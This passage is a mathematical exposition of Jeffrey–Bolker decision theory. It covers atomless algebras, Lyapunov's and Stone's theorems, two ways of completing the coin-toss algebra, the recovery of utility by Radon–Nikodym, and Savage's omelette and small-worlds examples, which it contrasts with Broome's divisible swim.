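The test needs three propositions that are incompatible with one another, so it can't be applied directly to propositions that overlap. Broome solves this problem in one of his proofs with a lemma of Bolker's. The lemma lets him replace the three propositions in that proof with three that are incompatible with one another, each with exactly an eighth of the probability and an eighth of the value of its original. Each replacement therefore has the same desirability as its original, so the test can use the replacements.

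### From halves to numbers

The middle of the line, [0.25, 0.75], and the rest of the line both have probability 0.5 and desirability 0.5. An observer can see from the ranking that they tie with each other and with ⊤. But the observer cannot test them directly for equal probability, because the test needs a third proposition that overlaps neither, and together they cover the whole line.

The solution is to divide each of them again:

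| Quarter | Region |
|---|---|
| inner middle | [0.375, 0.625] |
| outer middle | [0.25, 0.375] with [0.625, 0.75] |
| inner ends | [0.125, 0.25] with [0.75, 0.875] |
| outer ends | [0, 0.125] with [0.875, 1] |

All four quarters tie with ⊤. The test for any two of them can take its third proposition from the other two. For example, the observer can use [0.625, 0.75] to compare the inner middle with the outer ends, and both combinations come out at 0.5625. Every pair passes, so the four quarters are equally probable. Since their probabilities must add up to 1, each has probability 1/4.

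With more halving, the observer can measure other propositions that tie with ⊤. For example, [0.35, 0.65] contains the inner middle, which has probability 4/16, and lies inside a slightly wider interval with probability 5/16, so its probability is between 0.25 and 0.3125. With pieces of probability 1/1024, the bounds narrow to 307 and 308 pieces, or about 0.2998 and 0.3008. Further halving brings both bounds as close to 0.3 as we like.

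The Russian mathematician Sergei Bernstein derived numerical probabilities from equally likely propositions in 1917. He took "equally likely" as a basic notion, while in Bolker's theory an observer has to infer it from preferences. In *Axiomatizing the logic of decision*, Jeffrey compares the role of Bolker's theorem to that of Hölder's theorem and related theorems in measurement theory, which show when an ordered system of quantities that can be added together has a numerical scale. We can measure a length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end, but the observer of the dart player has no such standard and has to divide the propositions themselves into equally likely parts.

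### Lyapunov's theorem

The middle quarters and end quarters work because the line is symmetrical. For the general case we need a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940. According to Broome, Bolker also proved it in his 1966 paper.

Plot every proposition as a point, with its probability p on one axis and its value v on the other. The theorem says that if the algebra has no atoms, the plotted points form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. (The theorem holds for any finite number of measures, not just two, provided that the algebra is complete and has a countably additive probability that is positive everywhere except at ⊥.)

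We can calculate the set for the dart. Among regions of length p, [0, p] has the lowest value, v = p²/2, and [1 − p, 1] has the highest, v = p − p²/2. As an interval of length p slides from the left end of the line to the right, v passes through every number in between. The set is therefore the lens-shaped region between two curves that meet at (0, 0) for ⊥ and (1, 0.5) for ⊤. At p = 0.5, for example, v runs from 0.125 to 0.375.

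Suppose the player could distinguish only the left half of the line from the right half. His algebra would have two atoms, and the lens would shrink to the four points (0, 0), (0.5, 0.125), (0.5, 0.375) and (1, 0.5). No proposition would lie at (0.5, 0.25), the point halfway between ⊥ and ⊤, so he couldn't divide ⊤ into two equally good and equally probable parts.

Without atoms, every proposition has such a division. The set of points for the parts of a proposition A includes the points for ⊥ and for A, so by the theorem it also includes the point halfway between them. Some part of A therefore has half of A's probability and half of its value, and so has the same desirability as A. The rest of A also has half of each. When A is made of finitely many intervals, the middle halves of those intervals together form one such part.

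Broome applies the theorem to several people who rank the same atomless algebra. For every number p from 0 to 1, there must be a proposition to which they all give probability p and which they all rank level with ⊤, however much they otherwise disagree. Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier's *How to cut a cake fairly* (1961), which Bolker cites in his 1966 paper, is about a closely related problem. People with different tastes can always divide a cake so that everyone thinks all the shares are exactly equal, as long as every crumb can be divided.

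However, Lyapunov's theorem applies to measures, and an observer who has only a ranking doesn't yet have any. The theorem explains why an atomless algebra with a P and a v contains all the halves we need, but we have to prove separately that P and v exist.

### Bolker's function

Bolker named the expression x·P(A) − v(A) the "jeffrey function", after Jeffrey. It is zero when x is the desirability of A. For the stretch [0.5, 0.7], it equals 0.2x − 0.12, which is negative when x is below 0.6 and positive when x is above 0.6.

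In his 1998 talk, Bolker asks what the function means and says he may rename it once someone knows. It could measure the expected gain from an exchange. If the player could receive something worth x instead of his winnings whenever the dart landed in A, he would expect to gain x·P(A) − v(A). But this reading requires the artificial gambles that Jeffrey wanted to avoid, and it works only when the function has this straight-line form.

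For each fixed x, the function is a measure, since its values add up over incompatible propositions. We can add measures and multiply them by numbers, as we can with arrows on a page. Every measure in the dart player's family is a combination of two, P and v, so the family lies in a plane. According to Bolker, the central point of his proof is that the agent's preferences are impartial if and only if these measures span exactly two dimensions.

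To see what impartiality excludes, suppose instead that the player hates disappointment. He values a region at the number x for which the average excess of its points above x is four times their average shortfall below x, where each average counts points on the other side of x as zero. His jeffrey function counts each point below x at four times its distance from x, and each point above x at minus its distance. The function is still additive for each x, and it still rises with x and crosses zero once. By Bolker's more general theorem, the player's ranking therefore satisfies averaging, and continuity also holds.

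The disappointed player values a compact region, [0.24, 0.39], and a scattered one, [0.1, 0.2] together with [0.8, 0.9], equally at 0.29. When each is joined with a good proposition ([0.63, 0.73] together with [0.9, 1]), both rise to 0.44, so they seem equally probable. But joining them with the bad proposition [0, 0.1] instead lowers the compact region to about 0.12 and the scattered one only to about 0.18. The two tests give different results, which violates impartiality, so no P and des fit his ranking. The measures in his family each have a kink at a different x, and together they span infinitely many dimensions.

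This player's algebra is complete and atomless, so endless division alone doesn't produce probabilities and desirabilities. We also can't criticise him the way we criticised the civil servant, because his rule never violates stochastic dominance. Many people dread disappointment, and decision theorists have long disputed whether this is irrational. So impartiality has more content than it seems to when we describe it as a consistency check on a test for equal probability. Bolker compares impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and asks how much decision theory is possible without it. He also asks for interesting rankings whose measures span three dimensions.

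### What the ranking leaves open

The observer cannot recover everything even for the original player. The halving above used only propositions that tie with ⊤. The same method gives probability ratios among propositions that tie at any other level, but it does not directly compare propositions at different levels, such as the left and right halves of the line.

Suppose a second player thinks the dart tends to land towards the right. For him, the probability of a region is the integral of 2x over it, and landing at x is worth −1/x. To get the desirability of a region, we first multiply −1/x by 2x and integrate over the region, which gives −2 times its length. We then divide by the integral of 2x, which gives −1 divided by the region's average position. This rises whenever the average position rises, so the second player ranks all regions in the same order as the first.

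| Region | P, first player | des, first player | P, second player | des, second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −4 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.33 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −2 |
| ⊤ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |

They agree on the probability of [0.4, 0.6], which ties with ⊤, but disagree about whether the right half of the line is likelier than the left. Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows this disagreement, and Bolker explains it with the same plane of measures. The dart player's plane contains a wedge of measures that are never negative, including length and the integral of 2x, and more than one of them can serve as the probability.

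If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the wedge narrows to a single line. One of Broome's counterexamples uses such a utility, log x − log(1 − x), which falls without limit near 0 and rises without limit near 1. Adding any nonzero multiple of it to a constant produces a measure that is negative somewhere, so only one probability fits the ranking.

The second player's utility, −1/x, is undefined at x = 0, but this doesn't affect how he ranks regions of positive length, because a single point has zero length. Changing the first player's utility at 0.3 to a million would also leave the average over every such region the same. The same is true of changing it at every fraction between 0 and 1, since the fractions are countable and so have a total length of zero.

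Bolker notes that P and v together determine the underlying utility, which is the rate at which value accumulates per unit of probability. In the dart example, the desirabilities of shorter and shorter intervals around 0.3 approach the rate there, which is 0.3. But P and v determine the rate only up to a set of points of zero length. If the first player says he would hate to hit exactly 0.3 but is indifferent to coming arbitrarily close, he cannot express this in his ranking. He could if he gave that point a positive probability, perhaps because there is a magnet behind the board. The point would then be an atom, unless he divided it by some further distinction.

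### Kolmogorov's events without elementary events

In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard foundation, which begins with a set of elementary events, such as the exact points where a dart could land, and defines all other events as sets of them. His later paper *Complete metric Boolean Algebras* (Kolmogorov 1995), first published in French in 1948 and translated by Jeffrey, begins instead with the events themselves, as members of a Boolean algebra. He regarded elementary events as an artificial addition to the ordinary idea of an event. Including them also leaves the theory with possible events that have probability zero, whereas in his alternative only the impossible event does.

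The word "metric" refers to the distance between two events, which is the probability that exactly one of them happens. With the dart, [0.2, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.51] are 0.01 apart. "The dart lands at exactly 0.3" is at distance zero from the impossible event, so the two count as the same event. An algebra is complete in this sense if every sequence of events that get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the algebra. We can add any limits that are missing. The algebra that lacked the tie at 0.1101 consists of finite collections of intervals whose endpoints are fractions, and adding its missing limits produces the dart player's full algebra. We don't have to mention points to do this, although we can still ask whether they can be added afterwards.

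This is a good argument for taking events as basic, but it doesn't show that every event must be divisible. The sixty-four events that describe one roll of a die form a complete metric Boolean algebra with six atoms. Kolmogorov's distance also requires a probability from the start. Bolker had only a ranking, so he had to assume that the algebra was complete.

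## Endless coin tosses: whether worlds can be put back

Kolmogorov took events as basic and left the points out, but we can still add points once we have the algebra. An example is a coin tossed forever. As noted earlier, the propositions about finitely many of its tosses form an atomless algebra that is not complete. A string like HTT, which we will call a record, stands for the proposition that the first toss lands heads and the next two land tails. Every proposition in this algebra except ⊥ is a disjunction of finitely many records.

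The algebra is also countable, since we can list the records in order of length. In *On the isomorphism problem for measures on Boolean algebras*, Borodulin-Nadzieja and Džamonja (2011) call it the Cantor algebra and note that, apart from relabelling, it is the only countable atomless Boolean algebra. To see why, take two such algebras and match their propositions one at a time, alternating between the two. A new proposition from one algebra includes some of the pieces matched so far, excludes others and divides the rest. The other algebra has no atoms, so it contains a proposition that does the same to the corresponding pieces. The dart player's finite collections of intervals with fractional endpoints therefore have the same structure as the coin propositions, and so do the sentences of arithmetic if we count provably equivalent ones as the same, so whatever follows from the algebra alone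 holds for all three.

### Sequences as ideal points

Each proposition in the algebra is about finitely many tosses, so an infinite sequence of heads and tails determines whether it is true. But no proposition in the algebra is true of only one sequence, because infinitely many others have the same results on the tosses that matter to the proposition.

We can still represent the sequence by the collection of propositions it makes true. This collection contains everything that its members entail, and the conjunction of any two members. It also contains exactly one of each proposition and its negation. Mathematicians call a collection like this an ultrafilter. In the coin algebra, each ultrafilter corresponds to exactly one sequence, because for every n it contains either "toss n lands heads" or "toss n lands tails".

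Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, describes the same objects as functions that assign 1 or 0 to every proposition and respect "and", "or" and "not", and he calls them possible worlds. In one of his examples, there are three propositions: Brazil wins the next football tournament, Spain wins it, and France wins it. Only one team can win, so only four of the eight ways to assign truth and falsity to these propositions are possible, including the one in which none of these teams wins. Each of the four corresponds to an atom. An infinite algebra may have no atoms, but Mundici points out that the functions can replace them.

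In the 1930s the American mathematician Marshall Stone proved that this always works. By Stone's theorem, every Boolean algebra has the same structure as an algebra of sets. The points in these sets are the ultrafilters, and each proposition corresponds to the set of ultrafilters that contain it. "And", "or" and "not" become intersection, union and complement. The hard part is showing that there are enough ultrafilters to tell any two propositions apart. It is enough to show that every proposition A other than ⊥ belongs to one. With the coin, we can start from A and go down a list of all the propositions, adding each one if it is compatible with everything chosen so far and adding its negation if not. An uncountable algebra has no such list, so the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain infinite collections of choices exist without giving a rule for making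 them.

So worlds in Stone's sense are always available, but they need not respect infinite disjunctions. Take the propositions "the first head comes on toss 1", "the first head comes on toss 2", and so on. Their disjunction in the coin algebra is ⊤, because ⊤ is the only proposition about finitely many tosses that they all entail. The sequence of endless tails makes ⊤ true but each of these propositions false.

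In the dart player's complete algebra, every ultrafilter has this defect. It must contain one half of the line, one half of that half, and so on. The halves it leaves out have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so their disjunction is ⊤. The ultrafilter therefore contains the disjunction but none of its disjuncts. Mackenzie notes that this algebra does not have the structure of any collection of subsets of a state space if countable disjunctions must correspond to unions. A theorem by Loomis and Sikorski does provide points for such algebras, but each proposition then corresponds to a class of sets that differ only negligibly, rather than to a single set.

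### A proposal about minimal elements

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Abram Demski uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to argue that an agent's preferences need not come from a utility function on worlds. He treats a world as a maximally specific event and points out that the theory does not require any to exist. In the comments, a reader proposed recovering worlds by defining them as the minimal non-contradictory elements of the algebra's completion. For coin tosses, the reader said, these would be the infinite sequences. Demski accepted this and questioned only whether utility should be a function of such elements, because he worried about whether an agent could compute it.

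The proposal doesn't work, because the completion of an atomless algebra is also atomless. The completion adds the infinite disjunctions and conjunctions that the original algebra lacks, and it adds as little as possible, so every new proposition other than ⊥ includes some old proposition other than ⊥. In the coin algebra, we can divide that old proposition by another toss, so the new proposition has a more specific one inside it and isn't minimal. The same reasoning applies to any atomless algebra.

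In the completion, "every toss lands heads" is a contradiction, and so is the description of any other single sequence. "Every toss lands heads" ought to be the conjunction of H, HH, HHH and so on. If this conjunction were anything but ⊥, it would include some record, and every continuation of that record would have to consist of heads for ever. But every record can be continued with tails, so the conjunction is ⊥.

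The commenter probably had Stone's points in mind, and the proposal is correct if we define worlds as ultrafilters. We can also rescue it by embedding the algebra in the collection of all sets of sequences, where each single sequence is an atom. But that larger algebra is not the completion, because it changes disjunctions that the original algebra already had. For example, the disjunction of the first-head propositions is no longer ⊤, because it leaves out the sequence of endless tails, which is now an atom.

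### Two ways to complete the algebra

The completion in the commenter's proposal depends only on which propositions entail which, so we can call it the order completion. The other completion, Kolmogorov's, adds limits according to a distance defined by a probability P. Both produce complete algebras, but a proposition can be a contradiction in one and not in the other.

Let Rₙ be the proposition that tosses n + 1 to 2n all land heads. For a fair coin, its probability is 1/2ⁿ. The disjunction of R₁₀, R₁₁, R₁₂ and so on therefore has probability at most 1/1024 + 1/2048 + … = 1/512. But every record is compatible with at least one of these propositions, because some of the runs start after the record ends, so in the order completion their disjunction is ⊤.

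The fair-coin probability is therefore not countably additive on the order completion, since otherwise it would give ⊤ a probability of at most 1/512. No other probability is countably additive there either. Among the 2ᵏ ways to continue a record by k tosses, at least one has a probability of 1/2ᵏ or less, so we can choose for each record in the list a continuation so improbable that the chosen probabilities add up to less than 1/512. Every record is compatible with its own continuation, so the disjunction of the continuations is again ⊤.

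*Convergence and submeasures in Boolean algebras* (2017) shows that a complete algebra has a countably additive probability that is positive everywhere except at ⊥ if and only if it has a finitely additive one and is weakly distributive. The order completion of the coin algebra has no such countably additive probability. It does have a finitely additive one, as Borodulin-Nadzieja and Džamonja note, so it cannot be weakly distributive.

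According to *Measure Algebras* (2017), an algebra is weakly distributive if, for any sequence of divisions of ⊤ into countably many incompatible propositions, we can keep finitely many propositions from each division so that the disjunctions of those we keep tend to ⊤. For example, let the nth division be by the number of heads between toss n and the next tail. With a fair coin, we can keep the numbers below n and lose a probability of only 1/2ⁿ. These losses have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the runs stay within the limits from some toss onwards, and the disjunctions tend to ⊤. In the order completion, whatever limits we set, any finite record of tosses can continue with a run that exceeds the next limit. Runs therefore exceed their limits infinitely often, and the disjunctions do not tend to ⊤.

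Both completions consist of sets of sequences, with negligible differences ignored. In the completion relative to P, the negligible sets are those of probability zero. In the order completion, they are the meagre sets, which are countable unions of sets each so sparse that every record has a continuation avoiding it. The proposition "Rₙ is true for infinitely many n" is ⊥ in the completion relative to a fair coin and ⊤ in the order completion.

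The order completion is complete and atomless, as Bolker's theorem requires, but any P that the theorem produced for it would have to be countably additive unless the agent had no preferences. No P on the order completion is countably additive, so only an agent who is indifferent between all propositions can satisfy the axioms there. Any other agent needs a complete algebra that suits her beliefs. For example, "The proportion of heads tends to one half" is ⊤ for an agent who is sure that the coin is fair, and ⊥ for one who is sure that it lands heads two times in three. Bolker's theorem is supposed to derive the agent's probabilities from her preferences, but its assumption of a complete algebra already depends on those probabilities, because they affect which infinite disjunctions count as ⊤.

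Completion relative to P can also create atoms. Suppose an agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. She gives n heads in a row a probability of 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which never falls below one half. In her completion, "every toss lands heads" has probability 1/2, and no proposition in that algebra divides it. The commenter's definition would recover this sequence as a world, but none of the others. Because the completed algebra has an atom, Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to it unless she draws some further distinction.

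### Recovering a utility on sequences

An agent who is sure the coin is fair has no such atoms. If she ranks the propositions in the completion relative to P and satisfies all of Bolker's axioms, she has both worlds and a utility function on them.

The theorem gives her a probability P and a value measure v. Continuity makes P countably additive. The same calculation shows that v is countably additive too, because the gap in that calculation depends on both v(Aₙ) and P(Aₙ), so if P(Aₙ) goes to zero, v(Aₙ) must as well. We can therefore treat P and v as measures on sets of sequences. A set with probability zero counts as ⊥, so its value is also zero, which makes v absolutely continuous with respect to P.

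Absolute continuity is the condition for the Radon–Nikodym theorem, which says that there is a function u on sequences such that, for every proposition A,

v(A) = ∫ u dP, with the integral taken over A.

Dividing by P(A) shows that des(A) is the average of u over A. To construct u, for each number x, let Uₓ be the widest proposition such that the agent values every part of it at x or more. The utility of a sequence is the least upper bound of the numbers x for which the sequence belongs to Uₓ.

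Suppose a head on toss n is worth 1/2ⁿ to the agent and a tail is worth nothing. The desirability of H is 0.75, that of HT is 0.625, and that of HTT is 0.5625. As the record gets longer, its desirability approaches the total for the whole sequence. (If we read H as 1 and T as 0, the sequence gives the binary digits of a point between 0 and 1, and the total is that point's position. The agent therefore has the dart player's preferences.) The same thing happens for every integrable u, by a theorem of the French mathematician Paul Lévy. Along almost every sequence (all but a set of probability zero), the desirabilities of longer and longer records approach the value of u for that sequence.

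As with the dart player, the agent's preferences fix the utility u except on sets of probability zero. There are only countably many rules, so the sequences we could specify by a rule form such a set. The preferences therefore don't determine the value of u at any of these sequences.

The utility function does not even need sequences. Each Uₓ is a proposition in the algebra, namely that utility is at least x, so we can treat the function as a rule that assigns a proposition to each range of numbers, rather than a number to each world. The commenter on Demski's post also suggested this, by analogy with "pointless topology", which studies spaces through their regions rather than their points. On this definition, an agent who satisfies Bolker's axioms has a utility function even if no one adds worlds to the algebra.

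### Two gamblers

We return to propositions about finitely many tosses. An agent can have a probability and desirabilities for these propositions but no utility on sequences, as the following example shows.

Two gamblers start with 1 each and bet half of what they have on every toss of a fair coin. The first always bets on heads and the second always bets on tails. A win multiplies a gambler's money by 3/2 and a loss multiplies it by 1/2. The agent values a record with h heads and t tails at the first gambler's money minus the second's:

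des = (3/2)ʰ(1/2)ᵗ − (1/2)ʰ(3/2)ᵗ = (3ʰ − 3ᵗ) / 2ʰ⁺ᵗ

So H is worth 1, T is worth −1, HH is worth 2, and HT and ⊤ are each worth 0. Because the bets are fair, the desirability of each record is the average of those of its two continuations. For example, HHH is worth 3.25 and HHT is worth 0.75, and their average is 2. We can therefore extend des to all propositions about finitely many tosses by the usual formula. Averaging and impartiality hold because they hold for any ranking that comes from a P and a v.

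After a hundred tosses, some of the possible results are as follows.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.048 | 0.00014 |
| 60 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| 65 | 0.00086 | 8.1 |
| 70 | 0.000023 | 1,975 |

A gambler who wins as often as he loses is ruined, because a win and a loss together multiply his money by 3/4. In almost every sequence of tosses, the proportion of heads tends to one half, so both gamblers' money and the desirability of the record tend to zero.

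Suppose that some integrable utility u had these desirabilities as its averages. By Lévy's theorem, the desirabilities of longer and longer records would approach u along almost every sequence. They approach 0, so u would be 0 almost everywhere, and its average over the sequences that begin with heads would be 0. But that average should equal the desirability of H, which is 1. So no integrable utility on sequences has these averages under this P.

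Multiplying the first gambler's money after a record by the record's probability gives (3/4)ʰ(1/4)ᵗ, the probability that the record would have if the coin landed heads three times in four. The second gambler's money likewise gives the probabilities for a coin that lands tails three times in four. So v(A) is the probability of A with the first biased coin minus its probability with the second. Like P, v extends to a countably additive measure on sets of sequences. But all its positive value lies on sequences in which three quarters of the tosses land heads, and all its negative value on those in which one quarter do. With a fair coin, both sets have probability zero. Putting the sequences back therefore gives us worlds, with a probability and a measure of value on them, but v is not absolutely continuous with respect to P, so no utility function on the worlds has v as its integral. Assigning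 infinite utility to the sequences with three quarters heads would not help, because infinity times zero has no definite value.

### Why the example does not contradict Bolker's theorem

The gamblers' agent violates continuity. The propositions R₁₀, R₁₀ ∨ R₁₁, R₁₀ ∨ R₁₁ ∨ R₁₂, and so on get wider, and in the algebra of finitely many tosses their disjunction is ⊤, which has desirability 0. The agent therefore ranks the disjunction below H and above T, and continuity requires her to rank all but the first few propositions in the sequence between H and T as well. However, each proposition has a value of at least 0.056, mostly from R₁₀, and a probability of at most 1/512, so its desirability is above 28 and she ranks it above H.

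But an agent can violate continuity in this algebra without having unusual preferences. Suppose another agent cares only about the first toss, with heads worth 1 and tails 0. She has a perfectly good utility on sequences. If we replace each proposition B in the sequence above with "T, or H and B", the new propositions also widen to ⊤, which has desirability 0.5, but their desirabilities never exceed 0.002. She ranks "T or HH", which has desirability 1/3, below ⊤ but above every proposition in the new sequence, so she too violates continuity. The algebra causes the violation, because some of its disjunctions are far wider than the probabilities of their disjuncts would suggest.

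A better algebra would help only one of the two agents. The agent who cares about the first toss can extend her preferences to the completion relative to P, where the troublesome disjunctions are no longer ⊤ and all the axioms hold. The gamblers' agent can't do this while keeping the fair-coin probabilities. For her, "at least 70 of the first 100 tosses land heads" has a probability of about 0.00004 and a value of about 0.90, so its desirability is nearly 23,000. As the number of tosses grows and the proportion stays at 70 per cent, the probability goes to zero and the value goes to 1. Her v is therefore not absolutely continuous, since absolute continuity would require the value to go to zero as well.

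If an agent satisfies all of Bolker's axioms, the numbers it assigns to propositions can be derived from a probability space and a utility function, because the Radon–Nikodym theorem provides both. A review below Demski's post says that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework requires neither, but this is right only about agents who don't satisfy all the axioms, such as the gamblers' agent, who obeys the formula for desirability in an algebra that isn't complete.

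### Harmless constructions or idealisations

We can regard the worlds we have put back as harmless constructions, in which case the atomless theory is ordinary utility theory with the worlds removed for convenience. Or we can regard them as idealisations that never appear in an agent's preferences, so that a utility on them summarises preferences she already had.

Much of the mathematics supports the first view. Stone's theorem always supplies worlds, and under Bolker's full axioms the utility can be recovered too. Worlds are also useful for saying what holds in every possible case. For instance, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called a bookmaker's odds inconsistent if someone could place bets that made the bookmaker lose whatever happened, and Mundici uses possible worlds to make "whatever happened" precise.

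Yet Mundici also shows that, for bets on finitely many events, the finite algebra generated by those events is enough. The worlds in de Finetti's definition can be the atoms of that algebra, so they need not settle every proposition. Adding further distinctions doesn't change whether the odds are consistent. A defender of the second view can accept worlds in this sense.

Physics may seem to offer better support for the first view. In *Basic elements and problems of probability theory*, Primas distinguishes descriptions of what we know about a system from descriptions of the system as it is. No one can measure an exact initial state in classical mechanics, but Primas argues that such states are indispensable to good explanations, and that a statistical description of many systems presupposes an exact description of each one. If physicists can use states that nobody can observe, perhaps decision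 theorists can use worlds that nobody can rank.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because an exact initial state determines how a classical system will behave, whereas the utility of an exact sequence determines nothing about an agent's preferences. We can even delete every sequence that eventually becomes all heads or all tails without changing the completion relative to a fair coin, since there are only countably many of them. So the agent's preferences don't determine which worlds there are, let alone what each one is worth. Facts about the coin might determine which sequences are possible, but those facts come from physics rather than from her preferences.

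For an agent who satisfies all the axioms, then, the second view describes her preferences more accurately, although the first is harmless unless someone asks what a particular world is worth. Both views predict the same rankings.

The gamblers' agent is a harder case for the first view because she has no utility on worlds for the construction to recover. A defender could reply that her preferences are defective. If the two gamblers never stop, they almost certainly lose everything, so it is odd to care about money that shrinks to nothing. Valuing records this way would make sense if someone were going to settle up after a fixed number of tosses, but then her valuation would stop changing at that toss, whereas it actually never stops changing.

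This is a reasonable complaint, but it applies only to her preferences taken all together. For any number N, she ranks propositions about the first N tosses exactly as she would if the gamblers settled up after toss N. An agent who expects that settlement has a utility on sequences and can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms in the completed algebra. Any finite set of her preferences will fit some agent of this kind, so observing such a set could never show us that she lacks a utility on worlds, or that anyone else has one.

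## An omelette and a swim: final outcomes against divisible propositions

A theory of preference can begin with a utility on final outcomes or recover one from a ranking of propositions. Savage (1972) begins with one in *The Foundations of Statistics*. His theory, first published in 1954, is still the main rival to Jeffrey's. Savage's agent knows what each final outcome is worth to her and is uncertain only about which one she will get.

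### The sixth egg

In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. The table follows Savage's, with utilities added in brackets for illustration.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, and five good eggs wasted (0) |
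| break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash (7) |
| throw it away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted (7.5) | five-egg omelette (8) |

The columns of Savage's omelette table are states, each describing the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The cells contain consequences, which Savage defines as anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act.

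If the cook is 90 per cent sure that the egg is good, the expected utilities are 9 for the bowl, 8.8 for the saucer and 7.55 for throwing the egg away. At 80 per cent they are 8, 8.6 and 7.6, so the saucer is best. The bowl is best above 87.5 per cent, and throwing the egg away is best below 40 per cent. The cook's confidence changes the expected utilities of the acts but not the numbers in brackets. Assigning utilities to final consequences means assuming that a six-egg omelette is worth 10 to the cook, whatever else the cook believes.

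Savage keeps uncertainty out of the consequences by describing the states or the acts in more detail. If the cook isn't sure that one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage uses four states instead of two, so that each state also specifies whether it would. If a spoiled omelette would leave the cook wondering what to have for breakfast, Savage adds detail to the acts, as in "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

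Savage uses another example to show what counts as a consequence. Before a picnic, someone can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and she prefers the suit. She would change her mind if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage concludes that buying the suit and buying the racket are acts, and that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while the friends swim. His postulate P3 makes this general by requiring that learning some event has occurred never reverse a preference between two consequences.

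### Dividing the swim

Broome takes up Savage's refreshing swim and argues that it isn't a final outcome either. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does, she might drown. How much she wants to swim therefore depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Here are some numbers for a woman who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will swim. (In Jeffrey's theory her own act is a proposition with a probability, whereas Savage's acts have none.)

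| | P | des | v = P × des |
|---|---|---|---|
| she swims without cramp | 0.380 | 10 | 3.8 |
| she swims, gets cramp and survives | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| she swims, gets cramp and drowns | 0.001 | −1,000 | −1.0 |

We can calculate the desirability of the swim in two steps. Swimming with cramp has probability 0.02 and value −1.0, so its desirability is −50. Averaging this with the swim without cramp gives

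des(swim) = (0.38 × 10 + 0.02 × (−50)) / 0.40 = 7.

Or we can go straight to the three finer propositions:

des(swim) = (0.38 × 10 + 0.019 × 0 + 0.001 × (−1,000)) / 0.40 = 7.

We can also divide the swim by whether there is a lifeguard, which cuts across this table. Suppose she thinks a lifeguard is as likely to be there as not, whether or not she swims. Cramp would lead to drowning one time in a hundred with a lifeguard and nine times in a hundred without one. Nothing else depends on the lifeguard. Then swimming with a lifeguard has desirability 9, swimming without one has desirability 5, and the average is again 7.

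Jeffrey's formula always behaves like this. If we divide a proposition A into incompatible parts A₁, …, Aₙ, the formula gives

[P(A₁)des(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)des(Aₙ)] / [P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)] = [v(A₁) + … + v(Aₙ)] / P(A) = v(A)/P(A).

The parts drop out of the last expression because v and P both add up over incompatible propositions. So an agent can assign a desirability without first finding the right level of detail. The formula still restricts what she can assign. If she values the swim at 7 and a swim without cramp at 10, and thinks that one swim in twenty brings cramp, then she must value a swim with cramp at −50, whether or not she has considered that cramp could make her drown.

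Now suppose a game of tennis is worth 6 to her. She prefers the swim, but if she learned there was no lifeguard, the swim's value would drop to 5 and she would prefer tennis. So the swim isn't a consequence by Savage's own rule. He could divide it further, as he did with the bathing suit, but Broome doubts this process ever ends. Even the −1,000 for drowning may be an average over the different ways her family might manage without her.

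Broome raises the point because of the "ex post" approach to welfare economics, which he once defended. Under this approach, society should prefer one outcome to another if everyone does, but it need not follow people's preferences between uncertain prospects, because these depend on their beliefs as well as their wants. If everyone in a group preferred swimming to tennis only because they wrongly expected a lifeguard, a planner could overrule them. But the planner needs outcomes that people value independently of their beliefs. Broome accepts that in practice we can often find a workable line between outcomes and prospects. He considers the objection strong in principle, but not necessarily conclusive.

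### Small worlds

Savage anticipated much of this. In his example, Jones must choose between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. The value of these seemingly sure results depends on what else happens. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday in a warm place, and he will need the money if someone in his family falls ill. Savage writes that a consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

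Savage holds that, strictly, a person has only one decision to make, how to live, and would have to make it in view of every possible state of the "grand world". Binmore (2017) writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage dismissed any use of the theory outside a small world as "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". In Savage's book, however, these words describe planning one's whole life in advance in every detail. He keeps such planning as his model because he thinks people can approximate it when they confine their attention to a small world, such as the cook's kitchen.

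A small world groups the states of the grand world together. Its consequences are acts in the grand world, with uncertain results of their own. Savage worried that a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still give the wrong probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that the swimmer's small world has two consequences, swimming and staying at home, and that staying at home is worth 0 to her with or without a lifeguard. Each state specifies whether there is a lifeguard and how an endless series of coin tosses turns out. (The tosses are included to satisfy a postulate discussed later.) She prefers swimming to staying at home whether or not there is a lifeguard, so P3 holds.

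Her expected utility is 1/2 × 9 = 4.5 if she swims only when there is a lifeguard, and 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 if she swims only when there isn't. An observer who treats the swim as a prize of fixed utility will see that she prefers the first plan and conclude that she thinks a lifeguard is more likely than not, when she actually thinks the probability is 1/2. The observer can still fit all her preferences perfectly by giving the swim a utility of 7 and the lifeguard a probability of 9/14, since 9/14 × 7 = 4.5 and 5/14 × 7 = 2.5.

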